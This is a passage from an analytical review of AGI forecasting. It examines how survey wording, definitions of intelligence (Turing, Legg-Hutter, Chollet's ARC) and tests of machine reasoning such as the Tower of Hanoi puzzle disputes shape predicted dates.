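Averaging the years themselves would be worse. A few respondents gave enormous numbers, so the mean time to a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. The choice of curve is less important. A gamma distribution has two parameters and can't always pass through three points, so it sometimes badly misrepresents an individual's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Still, when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined results barely changed.

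### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

In each of the first three rounds, the FAOL date was more than sixty years later than the HLMI date, even though the two look like nearly the same event. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Both questions also included an instruction to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

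The size of the gap depends on the probability. Grace and colleagues give the 10% and 50% dates for 2023, and Adamczewski's reanalysis, using their method, supplies the others:

| Chance that the event has happened | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

Adamczewski's own 50% date for FAOL is 2110, slightly earlier than the published one. The choice between HLMI and FAOL moves the date by a decade or two for someone preparing for an early arrival, and can move it by centuries for someone who wants to know when the event will probably have happened. However, a date such as 2843 probably reflects the shape of the fitted curves more than anyone's beliefs.

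Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume science would continue "without major negative disruption". If people expected a war or an economic collapse to interrupt research, they would give later dates for FAOL. But this probably can't explain most of the gap. The median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance. If disruption alone accounted for the difference, and always prevented FAOL, respondents would have to think disruption was about 93% likely.

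The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before dating FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a job that is hard to automate may give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

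Respondents may also have understood the events differently. Grace and colleagues suggest that "occupations" may bring physical work to mind more than "tasks" does, or that people may have answered about adoption despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The jobs that people expected to be automated last are some evidence against the physical explanation. Computer and mathematical work was named most often, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Someone who expected robotics to cause the delay would be more likely to name a manual job, such as plumbing. The explanation is still possible, because a respondent could name one job and be thinking about many others when choosing a date.

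Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking about HLMI after the questions on occupations and about FAOL without them, while giving everyone the same assumption about disruption. If the forecast dates depended on the order of the questions and not the wording of the definitions, there would be little reason to treat HLMI and FAOL as different forecasts.

Adamczewski treats the HLMI and FAOL questions as two ways of asking about one event. He combines both sets of answers and takes the median of the individual curves instead of their mean, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that people report the HLMI result far more often than the FAOL result, so readers usually see the earlier date. Combining the answers fixes this, but if respondents had different events in mind, 2073 isn't a forecast of either one. Quoting both dates with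 the exact wording of each question would be safer.

The forecasts for individual tasks raise similar doubts about consistency. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar reward. That is three years after the date they gave for machines doing every task better than human workers. The two forecasts don't quite contradict each other, since human workers haven't solved those problems either, but they suggest that people weren't deriving their HLMI dates from a list of difficult tasks.

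### Asking for a year or a probability

Even with identical definitions, the form of the question changes the answer. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. When asked how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 50%, the median respondent answered 20. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median respondent answered 30%. The median answer reached 50% only when respondents were asked about 40 years.

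After curve fitting and averaging, the 50% point was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. Counting from 2023, the same definition gives 2040 or 2057. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing within a definition at ten to fifteen years, so this 17-year gap is slightly above their range. Grace and colleagues give both groups equal weight because they don't know which format is more accurate.

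The difference may be due to the fixed numbers acting as hints. People shown 10, 20 and 40 years may feel they should spread their probabilities across that range, while people shown 10%, 50% and 90% may feel each probability needs a reasonably near date. Whatever the cause, a ten-year change between two surveys means little unless both used the same format.

AI Impacts has kept its questions similar enough that its rounds can be compared. The HLMI date moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023. The latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from 104 years in 2022 to 56, but AI Impacts still can't explain why they differ.

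The latest round is already partly out of date, because respondents answered in December 2024, only a few months after developers began releasing models that reason at length. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey drew its names from.

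### Current forecasts by definition

More recent forecasts use other definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters, who answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026. In that survey, AGI has to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews that used a much looser definition. In that poll, AGI only has to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

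| Event | Who made the forecast | When | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research projects that take months | Researchers extrapolating trends | September 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| AGI, loose definition | 103 researchers, Cybernews poll | October 2026 | 2029 to 2031 |
| AGI under Metaculus's criteria | Volunteer forecasters | Early 2026 | About 2033 |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Ajeya Cotra | Early 2026 | More likely than not by early 2036 |
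| HLMI | AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AGI, 90th-percentile definition | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April to May 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| FAOL | AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | 2098 |

The dates don't all mean the same thing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the extrapolations behind the 2028 date tentative and attaches no probability to it. The Cybernews date is the range containing the median respondent's answer, and the poll is too small to put much weight on. The Metaculus date comes from a footnote by Sarma and colleagues, who put the platform's AGI forecasts at about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030.

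The panel's date needs the most care because 2050 is the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the chance would reach 50% only later. The experts were also predicting whether most of the panel would *agree* that AGI existed, which might happen some time after the machine first ran.

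A prediction about the panel has already been confused with a prediction about AI. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had presented an earlier result as a simple probability that AI would progress rapidly. After criticism, it clarified that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. That is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because if everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario, the chance that most of the panel would choose it would be zero.

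### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

The table supports Sarma and colleagues' view that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about dates. AI Impacts surveyed one population in one month and got dates 56 years apart by changing the event and the surrounding questions. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, but only 5.9% thought the same of superintelligence, which would considerably exceed the best human experts.

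But definitions can't explain all the differences between forecasts, because several harder events don't have later dates. A self-sufficient AI population would have to run mines, chip factories and power stations without human help. It is hard to see how machines could do that before they could do nearly every task, although HLMI also requires them to be cheaper than people. Yet Cotra's date for such a population is about six years earlier than the researchers' date for HLMI, so she and the researchers must disagree about how fast AI and robotics will progress.

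The panel's date is surprisingly late. HLMI includes physical work, which the panel's definition mostly excludes, so machines that met the HLMI definition would probably meet the panel's too. Yet the panel gave the later date, even before any adjustment for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The age of the AI Impacts answers doesn't explain the difference, because the HLMI date has moved earlier with each round, and newer answers would probably widen the difference. The panel's need to agree might explain a few years of it.

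People also disagree widely when they answer the same question. Among respondents whom Grace and colleagues asked when HLMI would reach a 50% chance, the middle 70% gave answers from 7 to 50 years. For FAOL the range was 20 to 200 years. Many of them don't seem to realise how far apart they are, since 44% of those who answered a separate question thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI. Respondents who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

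Experts disagree even when the event is unusually well defined. Mathematicians have established procedures for deciding whether someone has solved a Millennium Prize problem. Yet Sarma and colleagues report a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

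## Defining intelligence

Anyone forecasting when machines will match human intelligence has to define intelligence. The best-known proposed definitions come from Alan Turing, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and François Chollet. Each leaves someone to choose the tasks on which machines and people are compared, and that choice can change the forecast.

### Turing's test

Turing, a British mathematician, found the question "Can machines think?" too ambiguous, so in 1950 he replaced it with a game. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) try to follow his instructions closely in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place and tries to pass as human. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide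 wrongly as often" as in the original game, so on this reading the machine passes if it fools people at least as often as the man does.

Most researchers don't run the original game, and instead test whether interrogators can identify the machine more often than chance. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, in which interrogators chatted with a person and a machine at the same time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang, and in 36% without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, so they weren't just guessing. In a later study with 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59% with the persona.

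Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. With no time limit, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, but they were right in only 16 of 37 man-woman games. A weaker model and a less effective prompt seem more likely explanations than the extra time, since the length of a game didn't significantly predict accuracy and GPT-5 passed at 15 minutes. GPT-4-Turbo was already old, and its instructions asked for formal language with frequent grammatical mistakes. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also found the related model GPT-4o easy to spot when it had no persona.

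Whether a machine passes also depends on the pass mark. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. In 1952 he said it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass the test itself. The organisers of an event marking sixty years since his death treated the 70% prediction as the pass mark, and announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 without its persona in 64% of games, so it would pass with a mark of 70% but fail with a mark of 50%.

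A forecaster can fix the pass mark in advance, but the test is also a poor measure of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a real person. A machine can therefore lose by being too capable, for example by instantly multiplying two large numbers. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won because they made mistakes like a human would.

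Passing the Turing test settled little, since a machine that can chat convincingly for five minutes may be unable to do most jobs. A defender of the test could reply that interrogators may ask anything, so experts with several hours and a reward for being right could probe any ability. Jones and Bergen propose that future studies use longer games, expert interrogators and incentives. That harder version would be a better target for forecasts, but it would still penalise a machine for being better than people.

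### Legg and Hutter's formula

A definition that doesn't mention people would avoid that problem. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but a good learner would change its guess if the coins were biased.

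They then turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and Υ(*π*) is its universal intelligence. The sum Σ covers every environment *μ* that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer called the *reference machine*. Each additional bit halves the weight 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), so simple environments count most.

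There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

Suppose there are only two environments, each with 100 rounds of the coin game and a reward of 0.01 for every correct guess. In the first, the coins are fair. In the second, they follow a complicated hidden rule, and only 20 rounds produce exactly one head. Agent A always guesses one head. Agent B spends the first 40 rounds trying the other guesses. With fair coins, this lowers its reward by about 0.1. In the second environment, it gets 20 of the first 40 rounds right, then works out the rule and gets the remaining 60 right. The bit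 lengths below are far shorter than any real program's, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Hidden rule | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Agent A scores 0.5/4 + 0.2/32, or about 0.131. Agent B scores 0.4/4 + 0.8/32, or 0.125. B earns much more reward overall, but A counts as slightly more intelligent because the fair coins have eight times the weight.

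Now suppose someone chooses a reference machine with the hidden rule built in. On this machine, the rule takes 2 bits to describe and the fair coins take 5. A's score falls to about 0.066 and B's rises to about 0.213. B now scores more than three times as high as A, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter expected the reference machine to matter little. Switching machines changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other, and they say this number is small for reasonable machines. But a difference of three bits was enough to reverse the ranking above. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that on other machines AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any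 computable strategy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Excluding such contrived machines would require a way to tell which machines are natural, which Leike and Hutter describe as a big open question.

The exact score is also impossible to calculate. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that works requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and offer an approximation. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed another practical test. According to the AGI Society, it measures how well agents adapt in software-generated interactive environments and can accommodate agents of different levels and speeds. Any test of this kind needs a rule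 for generating environments, so its designer still has to make a choice much like the choice of reference machine.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters for forecasting because the formula's weights are unrelated to what people need done. An environment that takes 1,000 more bits to describe than another gets 2^1000 times less weight, so a machine could master a realistic job with almost no change in its score. A forecaster could still use a particular approximation, with a human baseline, as a target, but the forecast would then be about one benchmark and would lack the universality that made the formula attractive.

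### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

Legg and Hutter's formula counts rewards, regardless of how the agent became good at earning them. If a programmer wrote the hidden rule into agent B before the game, B would score even higher without learning anything. Legg and Hutter knew that skill differs from adaptability. They noted that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless without significant human help.

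Chollet, an AI researcher, built that difference into his definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper, he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. A simplified version of his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far a good solution must go beyond what the practice examples show. Suppose two programs reach the maximum skill of 1 on a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/0.3, or 2. The second has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, so it scores 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. They play equally well, but by this measure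 the first is four times as intelligent. Chollet's full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

He created a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test the idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, such as "fill in every closed shape". The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzles require few priors, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and little experience, since each gives only a few examples. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles private so that memorised answers won't help. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format but often combines several rules or makes a rule depend on context, which makes it harder for a program to succeed by searching through huge numbers of simple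 rules.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for years, until OpenAI's o3 model reached about 76% in December 2024. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) gives 24% as the best result in the 2025 competition on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which people solve easily. By 2026, the best scores were about 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95% on ARC-AGI-2. The rise from 24% to 95% partly reflects different conditions, because competition entrants had limited computing power.

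These scores measure only skill, so they don't show that a machine meets Chollet's definition. A developer can train a model on the public puzzles and on thousands more generated in the same style, and the score doesn't account for that extra experience. Two models that score 95% could therefore differ greatly in intelligence as Chollet defines it. The scores do show that models can apply unfamiliar rules, at least within this format, rather than only recall stored answers. The AGI Society reports that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks, cautions that even saturation of their successor, ARC-AGI-3, would not prove AGI.

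A forecast based directly on Chollet's definition would need a figure for each model's relevant experience, and AI companies don't publish enough about their training data to calculate one. A more practical target would be a model's score on a new kind of puzzle announced only after the model finished training. This would prevent developers from training the model on that kind of puzzle, though it wouldn't measure efficiency exactly.

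### Is generality always relative to a set of tasks?

Aguilera Briones applies rival definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Definitions based on task performance support the claim, while those based on skill acquisition or psychological testing don't. Definitions based on economic effects give no clear answer without evidence about whether these systems replace workers. He made these judgments alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and ARC scores have risen since then. But the results could still differ by definition today, because a high score doesn't necessarily show efficient learning.

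Majumdar's argument that AGI is undefined without a stated distribution of tasks goes further, because it means that even a single definition has no fixed verdict. His full definition also requires a scoring rule and a budget of time and computing power. He sets nine conditions, including breadth, transfer from one task to another, and robustness. The condition for breadth is:

P(score ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

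where *θ* is the pass mark on each task and *δ* is the share of failures allowed. He concludes that predictions of AGI by a certain year are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks and how to evaluate them.

He is right that the verdict can change with the distribution, but his proof has a gap. He compares a distribution containing a single task, which the machine does well, with another containing a single task, which it does badly. He doesn't check whether the machine meets the other conditions, such as transfer, in the first case. Still, a machine that met all nine conditions under one distribution would fail the breadth condition under another made up mostly of tasks it couldn't do.

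Majumdar's stronger claim, that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can overturn the verdict, doesn't follow. His proof requires a change larger than *δ*. Suppose the rules allow a machine to fail 10% of tasks and it fails 4%. Moving up to 6 percentage points of weight onto tasks it fails raises its failure rate to at most 10%, so it still passes. An arbitrarily small change can overturn the verdict only if the machine is already at the limit. His theorem against universal robustness has a similar flaw, since the proof works only if the rules allow no failures.

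He also claims that no test with a finite number of tasks can keep its error rate below one half for every distribution when used to determine whether a machine is AGI. But the inequality at the end of his proof doesn't follow from the earlier steps. If a machine fails either none of the tasks or 20% of them, a random sample of 100 tasks will almost certainly show which. A test can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of 9.99% from one of 10.01%, but that familiar problem arises with any threshold and affects only close cases.

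The most ambitious claim is that no program can decide, for every machine, whether it is AGI. Majumdar relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what other programs compute. The theorem applies to programs in general, including ones that never stop, whereas his definition covers only machines that stay within a budget. If there were 1,000 tasks with a limit of one hour each, a tester could run a deterministic machine on all of them and count the failures. Exact certification would be harder with infinitely many tasks, but a large sample could still give a good estimate.

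One of Majumdar's correct results suggests a way to avoid choosing weights. If every distribution over a finite list of tasks is allowed, a machine's lowest possible average is its score on its worst task. A machine that passes every task on the list therefore passes under every distribution. In the earlier example with five tasks, the date for "all tasks" was 2041 under both sets of weights. Targets such as HLMI avoid weights in the same way, though someone still has to decide what counts as a task.

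Even if generality is relative to a distribution of tasks, "category error" is too strong a label for most predictions about AGI. Herbert Simon's failed prediction didn't specify a distribution, but it was wrong under any sensible one. When machines pass under some reasonable distributions and fail under others, a forecaster can publish the list of tasks and give a separate date for each set of weights that people care about.

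A forecaster can also build in a margin for disagreement over how much each task should count. If the bar is 90% but a machine has to pass 96% of the published tasks by weight, the verdict will hold for anyone who would move no more than 6% of the total weight among the listed tasks. Switching from office work to nursing is a much larger change and would need its own forecast.

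## Defining reasoning

"Reasoning" can mean the process of drawing conclusions by steps that follow from one another, or it can mean producing correct answers to problems that people solve by such steps. A published list of tasks specifies what a machine has to get right, but people who deny that machines reason often object to how the machine reaches its answers. Testers can measure whether answers are correct but can only infer the process, so we may never be able to determine whether a forecast about the process came true.

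### Definitions from logic, psychology and AI

Logicians call an argument valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is a premise or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. These definitions apply to the written argument, whether a person or a machine produced it.

Psychologists study how people reach conclusions, so they count bad reasoning as reasoning. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. About one person in ten chooses correctly. Most people succeed when the rule is about who is old enough to drink beer, although the logic is the same.

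In Google DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy, Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles or drawing inferences. They list deductive, inductive, abductive, analogical and mathematical reasoning. Induction means generalising from examples, and abduction means inferring the most likely explanation. Either can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so "valid" can't have its strict logical meaning here.

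Burnell and colleagues also intend their taxonomy to cover what a system accomplishes and not how, but they add that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, which depends on how the system works. Their category of mathematical reasoning includes basic arithmetic, so a tester who looked only at results would credit a pocket calculator with some mathematical reasoning, while a tester who applied the exclusion might not.

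A system can satisfy one meaning and fail the other. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks take seven moves. A program that stores those seven moves and prints them gets the right answer without inferring anything. Conversely, someone who believes that all metals are solid at room temperature can validly reach the false conclusion that mercury is.

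Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, try to define the process precisely. A system reasons if it produces a sequence of moves in which

*V*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) = 1 for every step *t*, and the final state is in *G*

where *sₜ* is the state of the puzzle, *aₜ* is the move, *V* is 1 for a legal move and 0 for an illegal one, and *G* is the set of goal states. This is stricter than marking only the final answer. But the program with the stored list still passes, because the definition covers the moves a system writes down and not how it found them.

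### Changing the numbers

Researchers therefore look for problems on which recall and inference would give different results. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took school arithmetic problems from a popular benchmark and changed the names and numbers. A solver who understands the original should find the new versions no harder, but every model they tested did worse when the numbers changed. The researchers also added clauses that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, and clauses of this kind reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

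Those models are long out of date, but the method is still useful. It needs a human baseline because people make similar mistakes. In a French study from 1980, researchers told primary school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most pupils calculated an answer from the numbers of animals. A drop in accuracy after rewording is evidence that a solver relies on the form of the question, but it doesn't distinguish machines from people unless people take the same test.

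### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Another way to separate recall from inference is to keep a puzzle's rules fixed and make it longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from Apple, did this with the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a row by sliding forward or jumping over each other. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

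The researchers collected 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. They compared models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both solved almost none.

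With reasoning switched on, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. It almost always failed with eight disks, which take 255. As puzzles approached the size at which models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the instructions didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a large Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models had seen few examples of them in training.

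Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote. He argued that the experiments had measured the limits of the test. His clearest example was River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had scored models as failing these puzzles. They removed the unsolvable puzzles, but pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

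Lawsen also blamed limits on output. At about 10 tokens (short pieces of text) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. He accepted that the collapse came with far fewer disks, and suggested that models cut long answers short before reaching the limit, as in one output that read "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But stopping early can't explain illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that, with eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

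Finally, Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one may only require recall. A working program is a good product but weak evidence of the process behind it, because the puzzle is a standard exercise for programming students.

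### Why a collapse is hard to interpret

Utsho and colleagues expect accuracy to decline gradually if a model really follows an algorithm, and to collapse abruptly if it matches patterns. However, they also give a formula that undermines this test. With independent mistakes, a solver that gets each move right with probability *p* completes *L* moves with probability *p*^*L*. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2^*n* − 1 moves with *n* disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length:

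| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 2% |

If a solver knows the method perfectly but makes an average of one error per thousand moves, its accuracy still collapses as the puzzle grows from 8 to 12 disks, so an abrupt collapse is compatible with either explanation.

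A constant error rate per move can't fully explain Apple's result, though. A model that nearly always solves the puzzle with five disks must get about 99.9% of moves right, and at that rate it should solve it with eight disks about three times in four. Claude almost never did, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

### The later replications

Two replications tested whether giving models more room to answer, or less to keep track of, would prevent the collapse. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) used up to eight disks and confirmed that no answer ran out of space, but the collapse remained. It came even earlier when software kept track of the disks and the model chose one move at a time, because models fell into loops. However, the study ran each puzzle only once, and its move-by-move test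 used models without extended reasoning.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with ten attempts at each size. It still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

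This is probably because a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. One pair can escort the others across, one pair at a time, so the solver can repeat the same procedure for all 197 crossings. With a boat for three, far fewer sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of puzzles.

Other researchers changed the software around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. The system gave each move to a separate model call, chose among several answers by vote and discarded suspicious ones.

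In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this approach works less well on Checker Jumping. They supplied the strategy, so models only had to carry it out. Models made almost no errors on most moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time, so voting confirmed the mistake. Having the model look eight moves ahead helped. o4-mini then solved puzzles with 13 checkers a side in 76% of runs, and GPT-5.2 solved 17 a side in 80%. In Apple's experiments, models had collapsed with as few as four a side. The hard moves differed from model to model, which suggests that their difficulty comes more from each model's quirks than from the puzzle's logic.

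Newer models still show this pattern to some extent. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% past some level of complexity.

Apple's results still support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Without tools, the reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures, even when given the method. This matters for forecasts of long, unsupervised work. But Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people, and most people would probably make a mistake if they had to write out 255 moves without a board, yet few would conclude from this that they couldn't reason.

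### Problems with no answer to recall

New problems are a more direct test. Shojaee and colleagues report that human contestants scored higher on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, but models scored lower. If the 2025 problems were no harder, the most likely explanation is that the models' training data included some of the 2024 problems.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system solved about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but faulty problems can't explain most of the rise, since the best system in 2025 also failed nearly all the sound ones.

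Tier 4 has no proper human baseline. The closest is a 2025 competition on easier FrontierMath problems, in which teams of mathematicians and students averaged about 19% in four and a half hours. Specialists with weeks to work would presumably do much better.

A problem can also look new when its solution has already been published. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the website listed the problems as "open" only because its owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. They were correct, and finding them was useful, but the model hadn't worked them out.

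Much stronger evidence came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The published results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

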